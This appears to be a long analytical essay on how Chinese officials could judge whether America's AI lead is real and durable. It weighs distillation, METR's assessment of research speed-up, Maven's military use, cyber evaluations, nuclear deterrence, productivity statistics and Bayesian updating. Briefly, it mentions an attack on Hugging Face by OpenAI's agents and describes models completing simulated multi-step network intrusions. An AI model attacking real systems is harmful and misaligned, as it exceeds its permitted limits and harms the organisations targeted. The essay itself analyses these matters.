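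China gets more recent information from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models. Beijing rejected the accusation and pointed out that many AI companies use the technique. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the claims were still contested, but that Washington might have to treat frontier models' outputs, as well as chips, as a form of technology transfer.

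If the accusation is true, American companies could slow China's progress by keeping their best models to themselves. Doing so would also make their lead harder for Beijing to see.

### Access that shortens the lead

Anthropic removed from the public version of the assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted this made METR's work harder to check but did not want to hand out a "road map", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The details that would best convince Beijing that the American lead is growing might also help Chinese companies catch up.

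The effect of a theft or leak depends on what China gets. A stolen training method would reveal a lead and help to close it. Stolen weights would give China a copy of the model at once, although China would still need chips to run it. A leaked table of test scores could alarm China's leaders by revealing the lead, but it would give Chinese engineers little they could use to catch up.

Even genuine secrets can mislead Beijing. METR had 11 weeks, access to internal data and the chance to question Anthropic's researchers, and both organisations are still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A spy with a few documents from one team would know far less. He might have an optimistic forecast without the reply from a colleague who thought it was wrong, or an account of one company's breakthrough with no information about its rivals.

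The evidence could also be planted. American intelligence might exaggerate the lead to discourage China from competing, or play it down to avoid provoking an attack. A careful Chinese intelligence service would look for confirmation from separate sources, but reports that seem independent could come from the same planted document.

Chinese leaders have another source of evidence in their own companies, and Washington can't easily tamper with it. If Chinese companies are about six months behind and use AI in similar ways, they should soon experience some of the acceleration that American companies had six months earlier. Chinese managers could check by comparing how long similar projects take with and without AI. A large speed-up in Chinese laboratories would make American claims more believable, and would also show that China had a loop of its own. If Chinese researchers with comparable models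 saw little speed-up, Beijing would have to work out whether American companies were exaggerating or Chinese companies had too few chips to get the same results.

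## What would show that AI had become military power?

Faster research gives American companies better models, but a better model can't change who would win a war until a military can use it. The military has to buy the software, connect it to sensors and weapons, train people to use it, and reorganise its headquarters around it. It also needs enough missiles, drones and secure computers to act on what the software finds. A military can fall behind in any of these areas, however good its country's models are.

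### Nine years of Maven

The American military's main AI system, Maven, began in April 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone footage. Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, October 2022) reported a complaint that Congress was holding the project up. The deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, did not order the military to make Maven a "program of record" until March 2026, and he set a deadline of the end of September. That status brings stable, long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

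Nine years is much longer than the lag of about six months between American and Chinese models. An army that received every model six months late but put it into use two years sooner than its rival would have the better AI in the field.

Beijing can follow military purchases most easily, because Washington publishes its budgets and many of its contracts. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. The defence budget for 2026 was the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion out of $1.01 trillion. About 70 per cent of that line is for uncrewed aircraft, and only $1.2 billion is for supporting software. Such figures are easy to misread. A Tom's Hardware headline puts the investment in Maven at $13 billion, ten times the contract ceiling given in the article itself.

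Integration and training are harder to judge from outside. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a claim by the Pentagon's AI chief that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access to Maven on 1 October. But having an account doesn't make someone a competent user, and even the number of users is uncertain. One official put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, while Tom's Hardware gave a figure of more than 20,000 active users in the spring. Perhaps many people have accounts that they rarely use.

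Changes in doctrine, the way a force plans and fights, would show up in manuals, exercises and the size of headquarters. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the American staff system as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model too slow for AI, and recommends smaller command teams. If American headquarters shrank and still ran large exercises well, Beijing would have better evidence that the military had adopted AI than it could get from any contract.

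### What AI did in the war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran in early 2026, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest documented test so far. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that planners used AI tools to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble the aircraft and weapons for raids. It also lists Venezuela among the places where armed forces have used AI in real operations. Palantir maintains that people still select and approve every target.

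The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used roughly 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is right, AI has cut the labour involved a hundredfold.

None of these figures shows how many targets American forces would have hit without AI, or how often the software picked the wrong building. Iran faced stealth bombers and a huge stock of guided munitions as well as Maven. A high daily count isn't proof of good AI either. Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with uncrewed systems, according to an analysis cited on SoylentNews. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but a Chinese analyst should still be wary of treating the American count of 340 a day as a technological leap.

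The people quoting the figures also had budgets to defend. At the conference where Stanley spoke, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, was promoting a plan for government-owned data centres that Congress had yet to fund. He said the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres and is short of secure computing power. That claim also supports his request for money, but if it is true, the national total of American chips is a poor guide to how many the armed forces could use.

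Stanley's admission about supplies is more credible because it doesn't make his department look good. He said the Pentagon is very good at using AI tactically but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. A war over Taiwan could easily last that long, and China could attack American networks and bases in ways that Iran could not.

Maven also depends on a private company's model, Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after months of argument over the model's safeguards. The dispute is evidence that Washington can't count on having the best American model whenever it wants, even if Chinese military researchers assume it can.

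The Iran war is still fairly good evidence that military AI is more than hype. But Beijing can learn little from it about how long an American advantage would last, since Maven mostly combines kinds of data and software that China also has.

### How Chinese officers judge the two sides

Chinese strategists worried about this kind of advantage long before Maven. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* traces the concern to the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces saw the battlefield, decided and struck faster than Iraq could respond.

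Public reactions in China to the Iran war differ widely in how much weight they give AI. Chuanguan News, a Sichuan outlet, presented the war as the first in which large AI models had worked inside a command centre. According to The Cipher Brief's *China's Military*, the media arm of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published "five lessons" that included superior firepower and self-reliance but did not mention AI. Those lessons were a 27-word social media post, however, which is thin evidence of what generals think. *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say* (Lendon, Zhuang and Chang, 2026) reports that Fu Qianshao, a former Chinese air force colonel, was struck mainly by how Iran got round American missile defences, and that he wants China to look for weaknesses in its own.

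More systematic evidence comes from Chinese-language journals, but it is older. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics on obstacles to military AI. Many feared that the PLA was behind the United States. They worried about poor military data, weak sensors, insecure networks and inadequate testing, and some doubted that AI could be trusted in combat. Because criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness. This is sensible, but it may make the writers look more pessimistic than they were.

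*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to July 2025, drawing on more than 100 journal and news articles. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A shortage of real combat data was again a major complaint. Wang and colleagues found concrete examples of Chinese units using AI in warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up battlefield decisions. The PLA could be keeping its successes secret, but Chinese officials, unlike their American counterparts, have no war to cite as evidence of AI's military value.

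Some of the articles they reviewed are directly relevant to preventive war. Three Chinese authors, one of them a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic country", obviously meaning the United States. Two others worried that an enemy would attack the computing centres and power plants behind China's military AI. So some Chinese military academics already think of data centres as targets, although these two were writing about defending China's own.

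Officers who believe China is behind may still expect it to catch up. Bresnick quotes Liu Guozhi, a retired lieutenant general, who called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The PLA's strategy fits that hope. According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say the PLA bets on incremental gains rather than waiting for breakthroughs. They think American procurement has long moved at a "glacial pace". A general who expects AI to help China catch up has less reason to fight before that happens.

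### Cyber attack is the shortest route

In cyber operations, a capable model can add to military power within weeks. An attacker can immediately use a flaw the model finds in an enemy's software, without a new factory or years of training.

Governments have long talked of cyber attacks as strategic weapons but have rarely achieved lasting strategic effects with them. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers couldn't reliably predict what their operations would do, secrecy rules hindered them, and there were never enough experts. He expects AI to help with all three, but mostly with the shortage of experts.

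Recent test results support him on that point. Before it tested Kimi K3, the UK AI Security Institute gave American models the same 32-step simulated attack. An American model completed it in three of ten runs in April 2026, and in May the figure was six of ten. With so few runs, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large almost one time in five. A model finishing at all is stronger evidence than the improvement, since the same work would take a skilled human many hours.

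In September, OpenAI rated its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI reserves the rating for models that could attack well-defended systems with little or no human help, and it restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities. The company was judging its own product, though the restrictions presumably drove away some customers.

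The simulated network has no live defenders to notice the intruder, disconnect a machine or change a password halfway through, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the model. A completed run therefore shows that a model can link many steps together against a passive target, but not that it could do so against a military network whose staff were fighting back. An attacker who breaks in still does not know whether a radar will fail on the right day and stay off for long enough, which is the first problem on Sulmeyer's list.

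The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is more realistic evidence, because the company and its staff were real. But Hugging Face was not a military target expecting an attack. Beijing could learn more by having Chinese models attack copies of its military networks while its own defenders are on duty.

An American lead in cyber could also end quickly, because open-weight models catch up within months and Chinese defenders can use them. The danger for Beijing is an attack before they do that causes lasting damage, and the most valuable target would be the system that controls China's nuclear weapons.

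### Could AI take away China's nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear retaliation is the main reason that war between China and the United States would be so destructive. If AI let Washington destroy China's nuclear forces or block their use, China could lose almost any dispute, and its leaders would fear for their survival. Fearon, whose theory of preventive war appeared earlier, thinks this unlikely in the volume from Perry World House and RAND. He uses "AGI" to mean anything from current models to superintelligence.

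He starts by claiming that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. So even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the United States conquer China. For that, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that disarmed China or a nearly perfect defence.

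A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Suppose, for illustration, that China had 100 launchers and the United States could destroy each one with 99 per cent reliability, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them would be only about 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent reliability it would be about 90 per cent, leaving a one in ten chance that at least one launcher survived to fire. A flaw common to the whole plan could make the result far worse, and the attacker could not rule one out by simulation.

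Fearon adds that China could respond by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its control systems off from outside networks. A cyber attack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He draws on work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be beyond any computer, however intelligent.

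Missile defence has similar problems. An attacker can overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. If missiles could no longer get through, a desperate state could look for other ways to deliver a bomb.

Fearon's argument applies to a state with "well-postured" forces, meaning that enough of them would survive an attack. He concedes that AI could weaken China's current deterrent, and that restoring it could involve a dangerous arms race. Much then depends on how long the restoration would take. China could change its launchers' routes in a week, but new submarines take years. A country whose rival's AI was improving every few months might not feel that it could wait that long.

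The United States could also gain bargaining power without disarming China completely. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected to lose two cities instead of 50, they would presumably bid higher, and China would have to concede more even though it still had a deterrent. Fearon considers such improvements, but he doubts that they would lead a leader to launch a first strike and worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis. His case against a disarming strike is strong, but it is less reassuring about bargaining, where the cause of preventive war lies in his own theory.

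The volume's editors and two other contributors raise a different objection, that a false belief in a coming first strike could be as dangerous as a true one.

### What Beijing could watch for

If the US Navy could follow every Chinese submarine, it would have strong reasons to hide this, so Beijing is unlikely to see proof. Beijing could look for indirect signs, such as new networks of underwater sensors or American ships that repeatedly appear near submarines on secret routes. A few encounters could be due to luck or a leak from a Chinese port, but those explanations would be much less plausible if the encounters continued across several submarines and crews.

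The Iran war offers a rough test of how well American forces can find mobile missile launchers. They destroyed launchers there, and Beijing would want to know what share they found and whether they found them before or after the launchers fired. Even a high share would prove little about China, which is much larger and has far stronger air defences. China can also run its own test by hiding launchers during an exercise and asking a separate team to find them with satellite images and the best Chinese models.

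Missile defence is the easiest of these signs to observe, because interceptors and radars are expensive and tests are hard to conceal. A successful test against one missile on a known path would show little, but repeated success against many missiles that manoeuvred and released decoys would be serious evidence against Fearon's argument, especially if Washington also bought enough interceptors to counter China's whole arsenal. The Iran war supports his argument, since cheap drones and missiles got through American defences in the Gulf. But those defences were not designed to stop intercontinental missiles, so the comparison is limited.

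### Better models or better armies?

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026) examines how AI might change four competitions in conventional war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It advises the American military to use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and leave their subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

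According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the advice on mass rests partly on a model that dates from the First World War. In the best-known model of that era, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 100 expensive drones fight 200 cheap ones, and each expensive drone is three times as effective as a cheap one, the expensive force has a strength of 3 × 100², or 30,000, and the cheap force has 200², or 40,000. The cheap drones win, and about 100 of them survive. The law assumes that every drone can reach and attack the enemy, which is doubtful for cheap drones over the Pacific.

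This part of the study should reassure Beijing. China makes more drones than any other country, and Lendon and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that its civilian factories could switch within a year to making a billion armed drones annually. That estimate deserves scepticism, but nobody doubts that China could outproduce the United States. The study's advice on deception also helps the side with something to hide, which supports Fearon's view that mobile launchers would survive.

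Mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out their commander's intent, suits the Americans better than the PLA. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. An army with that problem might use AI to keep decisions at the top, where a single failure or a cut cable could do the most harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA might instead use advanced AI to make up for its officers' weaknesses, although they found no proof that it had done so.

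Fearon expects the largest military gains to go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He thinks doing so depends more on government and society than on the AI itself. If the United States had the best models but kept buying small numbers of expensive weapons slowly, while China built cheap ones in bulk, the American lead in AI might barely reduce China's chances of winning. American forces would look much more threatening if they combined the best models with fast production and officers who were free to use both.

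## Could productivity and growth figures settle the question?

If AI did make American industry much more efficient, the gain should eventually appear in official productivity statistics. These are harder to dismiss than the claims of a company or a general, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes them, doesn't sell AI, and the national total includes companies where AI failed as well as those where it worked. But the statistics take a long time to show whether this has happened. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that two economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, have bet $400 on how much productivity will grow over this decade.

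### What the statistics measure

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined, including machines and materials. If a bakery buys a bigger oven and each baker makes more loaves an hour, its labour productivity rises, but its TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra equipment, flour and labour would explain. The difference matters because companies are installing huge numbers of chips, which could raise output per hour without raising TFP.

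Productivity and growth figures don't separate AI from everything else. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the American national accounts have no line for AI. The accounts include it in broader categories such as software, semiconductors and IT services, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

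Gross domestic product (GDP) is even easier to misread. A new data centre adds to GDP through construction and equipment spending, minus imports, before its chips have done any useful work. A building boom can therefore lift growth whether or not AI turns out to be worth the money. It can also lift prices. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that American smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, after data centres pushed up demand for chips and other components. Beijing could infer from such price rises that the spending is real, but not that it is paying off.

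### Why the gains come late

Economists call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

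Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, explains how such a delay distorts the statistics. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning the business around AI. Measured output falls to 95 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. Statisticians would have counted an office block built by those five as output, but they rarely count a better way of organising work. Later the redesign lets the 100 employees produce 115 units a day. Statisticians then credit the whole gain to TFP, although part of it is the return on an investment they never recorded. Measured productivity is therefore first too low and then too high, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

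For other technologies, Syverson and two co-authors found that the underestimate could last well over a decade. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are therefore about as likely if AI is transforming the economy as if it is hype, so they are almost useless for telling the two apart. An official who wants to believe in a coming American surge can also use the J-curve to explain away disappointing figures for ten years or more.

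### The latest figures

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, and quarterly growth varies a lot. Productivity was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019.

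Later revisions can also change the figures. The bureau first put growth in the second quarter at 1.4 per cent, then raised it to 2.1. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and new data for the end of 2025 raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. More than a quarter of the apparent acceleration of 0.7 percentage points therefore came from a single release.

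Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because he dates it to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small. New businesses were forming quickly and workers were changing jobs more often, which could explain the timing better. AI might nonetheless be contributing now. Four Federal Reserve economists, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, but they expect it to become large.

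Comparing industries is a better test than comparing dates, because AI should help most where companies use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, find that industries with more AI have had faster productivity growth. But a few industries account for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explains little of it. Syverson also finds a positive relationship, but it is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It more than doubles if he leaves out retail, where productivity jumped despite little use of AI. He warns against reading much into that, since dropping the case that fits a pattern worst makes the pattern look stronger.

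### How long would an acceleration take to stand out?

Productivity growth goes up and down from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Let s be the standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of how much it typically varies, and let g be the acceleration that AI causes. If the years are independent of each other, the average of n years has a standard error of s/√n. A common rule is to take an acceleration seriously once it exceeds two standard errors, which happens after

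n = (2s/g)²

years. The table assumes three values for s, with 1.2 points as the main case. The last column shows how much larger output per hour would be after five years than if it had kept growing at 1.5 per cent.

| Acceleration (points a year) | Years needed if s = 1.0 | If s = 1.2 | If s = 1.5 | Extra output per hour after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 23 | 36 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 3.5% |
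| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.6% |
| 5.0 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 27% |

The acceleration since 2019 is about 0.7 points and has lasted less than seven years, so in the main case it doesn't yet stand out. The formula also makes an acceleration look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes the old trend is known exactly. With s at 1.2, two standard errors on a trend measured over the twelve years from 2007 to 2019 come to almost 0.7 points, as much as the whole acceleration. A half-point acceleration would not stand out against that trend, however long an analyst waited. The analyst could use a longer history, but the trend was not stable over that longer period, since productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004.

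This delay is less of a problem for Beijing than it seems, because only small accelerations take decades to detect. An American economy 2.5 per cent larger after five years would hardly change who would win a war. Some AI enthusiasts predict productivity growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year, which has never happened across a whole economy. An acceleration that large would be obvious in the first full year of data, unless the J-curve hid it.

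Productivity and growth figures would not show an advantage that bypassed the wider economy. An AI system that broke into Chinese military networks would barely register in output per hour. A system that sped up research inside a single laboratory would also barely register, at least until its discoveries reached other companies.

### From more code to more software

The biggest measured gains from AI are in particular tasks, and programming is the best-studied case. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool, including agents that work on their own, made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. But they worked on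 only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and that work holds back the rest. Demirer and colleagues express this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is low. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, where x is the amount of code and h the amount of human review, output is

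(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If x and h both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both the code and the review doubles output.

An AI system that could review code reliably might have a much larger effect than one that only wrote more of it. A Chinese analyst who saw only modest gains today should therefore not assume that they will stay modest. He could watch the number of software releases, which would probably rise before national productivity did.

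More software releases would not prove that AI was making the economy more productive. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app stores, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. Their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger. Programming is also the field where AI has advanced furthest, so other work may show smaller effects.

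Surveys of companies suggest a similar gap between using AI and gaining from it. In July 2026, 22 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in its 2026 survey that the share of companies reporting any effect on profits was flat at 37 per cent, although more large companies were using AI agents widely. The two surveys cover different firms, so their percentages can't be compared directly. McKinsey's share also includes companies reporting any effect, however small, so the average gain could have grown while the share stayed flat.

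The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they have a reason to sound enthusiastic because they want to support their company's share price.

### What a crash would mean

Some Chinese academics expect the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble. The spending does require a lot of revenue. The four largest spenders plan to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026. If the buildings and equipment they buy last six years on average, they would have to earn about $120 billion a year after running costs just to recover that investment. If they invested the same amount every year, they would have to earn $730 billion a year by the sixth year. AI itself would have to earn somewhat less, because part of the spending supports other business.

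Carollo and colleagues report that revenue at the companies that build AI models has grown extremely fast. But analysts comparing revenue with spending have to avoid counting the same money twice. When a customer pays an AI company, which then pays Amazon for chips, both companies record revenue. Only the customer's payment shows that someone outside the industry wants the product.

Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, is optimistic about AI but acknowledged in November that share prices could fall steeply if the expected returns don't arrive. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* reports that his staff have sketched a scenario in which AI disappoints and the economy recovers without its gains. CNA's *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* mentions a further worry that AI companies' increasingly complex financing could cause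 trouble in financial markets.

A crash in AI share prices would show that investors had expected more profit than they got, but this could happen for several reasons. AI might not be useful enough. Or it might be very useful while competition, including from cheap Chinese models, kept prices too low for American companies to profit. Better methods could also let companies do the same work with fewer chips, leaving them with data centres they didn't need. In the last two cases AI would still be a real source of power, so Beijing would be wrong to treat a crash as proof of hype.

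Share prices collapsed in 2000 when the dot-com bubble burst, but Syverson dates the productivity boom to 1995 through 2004. A Chinese analyst who concluded in 2001 that the internet had been hype would have misjudged both the technology and the American economy.

After a crash, the chips would still be in the data centres and the researchers would still know how to train models. But companies would probably build fewer new data centres, and the existing chips would become outdated. A crash would therefore reduce how long the American lead lasts more than its immediate size. That would weaken the case for preventive war, as long as Chinese companies could keep investing.

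A continued boom would not prove that the American lead is real. CNA reported in November that Anthropic's planned share sale would value it at more than $1 trillion, but that price reflects a forecast of profits. The Federal Reserve (2026) finds that financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI, while output and employment show limited signs of a broad transformation. If Chinese leaders treated the price as independent evidence, they would mostly be relying on investors' guesses.

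### Would China gain less?

Even clear proof that AI had made Americans richer would not show that it had weakened China. In the earlier inequality, p − p′ is the fall in China's chances of winning a war, so American growth matters only if China doesn't keep up. Chinese companies can use models about six months behind the American ones, many of them free to download. If companies need ten years to reorganise around AI, a six-month lag makes little difference. The country that reorganises faster could gain more even with slightly worse models.

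The United States still has many more chips than China for running AI models, which could let American companies use AI more widely. China may also benefit more slowly if its factories are harder to automate than American offices. Syverson finds the highest adoption in information, finance and professional services, and some of the lowest in mining and construction.

Beijing would therefore have to compare American and Chinese gains, which is harder than measuring either alone. Suppose AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth in the United States and 1.2 points in China. If growth in each country varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the American acceleration would stand out from normal variation in about three years, but the gap between the two countries' gains would take more than a century to do so. Chinese local officials also have a career incentive to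 report good results, so the Chinese figures might be less reliable for Xi than the American ones.

Beijing would learn more about military power from manufacturing figures than from a national average, because a country at war has to replace its ships, drones and missiles. In the third quarter of 2026, American manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for business as a whole. It grew by 2.2 per cent in durable goods, the category that includes most weapons. One quarter proves little, but several years of rapid growth there, with no similar growth in Chinese factories, would worry Beijing much more than a boom in American software.

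## How would the signals add up?

An official in Beijing could receive a record test score, a new satellite image and a disappointing productivity figure in the same week. To combine them, he needs to know what he can infer from each kind of signal, how late it arrives and how easily someone could have tampered with it.

| Signal | Visibility from Beijing | Delay | Ease of faking | Bearing on size of lead | Bearing on durability |
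|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models and test scores | High for released models, very low for unreleased ones | Days, or months if a company holds a model back | Easy on public tests, hard on tests China runs itself | Weak | Weak for one release, fairly strong for a trend over a year or more |
| Chips, data centres and power | High for large sites, lower for the national total | None, since construction shows future capacity | Hard and expensive | Moderate | Strong, unless Washington relaxes its export rules |
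| Work inside the laboratories | Low | Months | Easy to exaggerate, hide or plant | Weak | Potentially the strongest |
| Military use | High for budgets, low for skill and secret programmes | Weeks in cyber operations, years elsewhere | Easy in peacetime, harder in war | Strong | Weak |
| Productivity and growth | High | Years, perhaps more than a decade | Hard | Moderate for the economy, weak for war | Weak |

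A sound case that the American lead is both real and durable needs at least two kinds of evidence, because no single kind of signal is strong on both size and durability. Military use is the best guide to whether AI changes who would win a war, but a poor guide to how long the advantage would last. Chips and laboratory work are more useful for judging how long the lead would last than how large it is.

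### A worked example

The official can combine evidence using Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. He starts with a probability for each possible explanation. When something happens, he multiplies each probability by the chance that the event would have happened if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that American AI is mostly hype, a 45 per cent chance that the lead is real but China can catch up, and a 15 per cent chance that the lead is real and durable. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows how much each of two events should change these estimates.

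| | Hype | Catchable lead | Durable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Chance of a record-breaking American model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Belief after a record-breaking model | 37% | 47% | 16% |
| Chance that the lag widens for four quarters | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Belief after the lag widens for four quarters | 17% | 38% | 45% |

American companies often break records, and would under any of the three explanations, so the new record raises the probability of a durable lead by only about one percentage point. A lag that widens for a whole year is much less likely if China can catch up, so it triples that probability.

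The result depends on guesses. The lag might often widen for a year even if China could catch up, because Chinese companies release their best models at irregular intervals. If the chance of that is 0.5 rather than 0.2, the probability of a durable lead rises only to 28 per cent. Officials can't really tell what a widening lag means unless they know how often it has widened and then closed again in the past.

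He should also treat a lack of change as evidence. If the lag doesn't widen for four quarters, the probability of a durable lead should fall from 15 to 6 per cent. That is a bigger change than a record-breaking model produces, but it is easy to miss because a lag that doesn't widen makes no headlines.

### Counting the same news twice

The official should count the record-breaking model as one piece of evidence, however many reports he receives about it. Once he knows about the model, further reports are about equally likely under all three explanations, so they should hardly change his estimate. Suppose he receives 20 reports, from newspapers, embassies, companies and his own intelligence service. If he treats each one as separate evidence, he will multiply by the same chances 20 times. His probability of a durable lead will then rise from 15 to 48 per cent, which is higher than a year of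 widening lag would justify.

Counting the same evidence more than once causes a larger error when the evidence is stronger. If he counts the widening lag three times, perhaps because three agencies used the same index, he will be 93 per cent sure of a durable lead when he should still be 45 per cent sure.

Signals can overlap in ways that are hard to spot. METR, for instance, used test scores as part of the basis for its estimate of how much research had sped up at Anthropic. An official who counted those scores as one signal and METR's estimate as another would be counting some of the same evidence twice. Investment, share prices and executives' forecasts also tend to rise together when people are excited about AI. The official should ask how surprising each new report would be given what he already knows.

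### Where the official starts

Two careful officials can see the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic initially assigns a 60 per cent probability to hype, 35 per cent to a catchable lead and 5 per cent to a durable lead. An alarmed colleague starts with 10, 50 and 40 per cent. After the lag widens for four quarters, the sceptic raises the probability of a durable lead to 21 per cent and his colleague raises it to 72 per cent.

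More evidence would bring their estimates closer. If the lag widened for another four quarters, and the chances were the same as before, the sceptic would reach 55 per cent and his colleague 90. But by then they would have disagreed for two years about whether China faced a serious danger. An official who started at exactly zero would never change his estimate, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

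Outsiders who want to predict Beijing's reaction to a new signal therefore need to know what its leaders already believed, and the public record contains little information about that.

### Combinations that would persuade, and some that would reassure

The most persuasive combination would be a widening lag together with research automation and military use. After four quarters of widening lag, the official in the main example puts the probability of a durable lead at 45 per cent. Suppose he then gets solid evidence that AI has doubled the pace of American research a second time, without a faster build-out of chips. If the probability of getting that evidence, given the widening lag, is 0.05 under hype, 0.2 under a catchable lead and 0.5 under a durable one, he should raise his estimate to 72 per cent.

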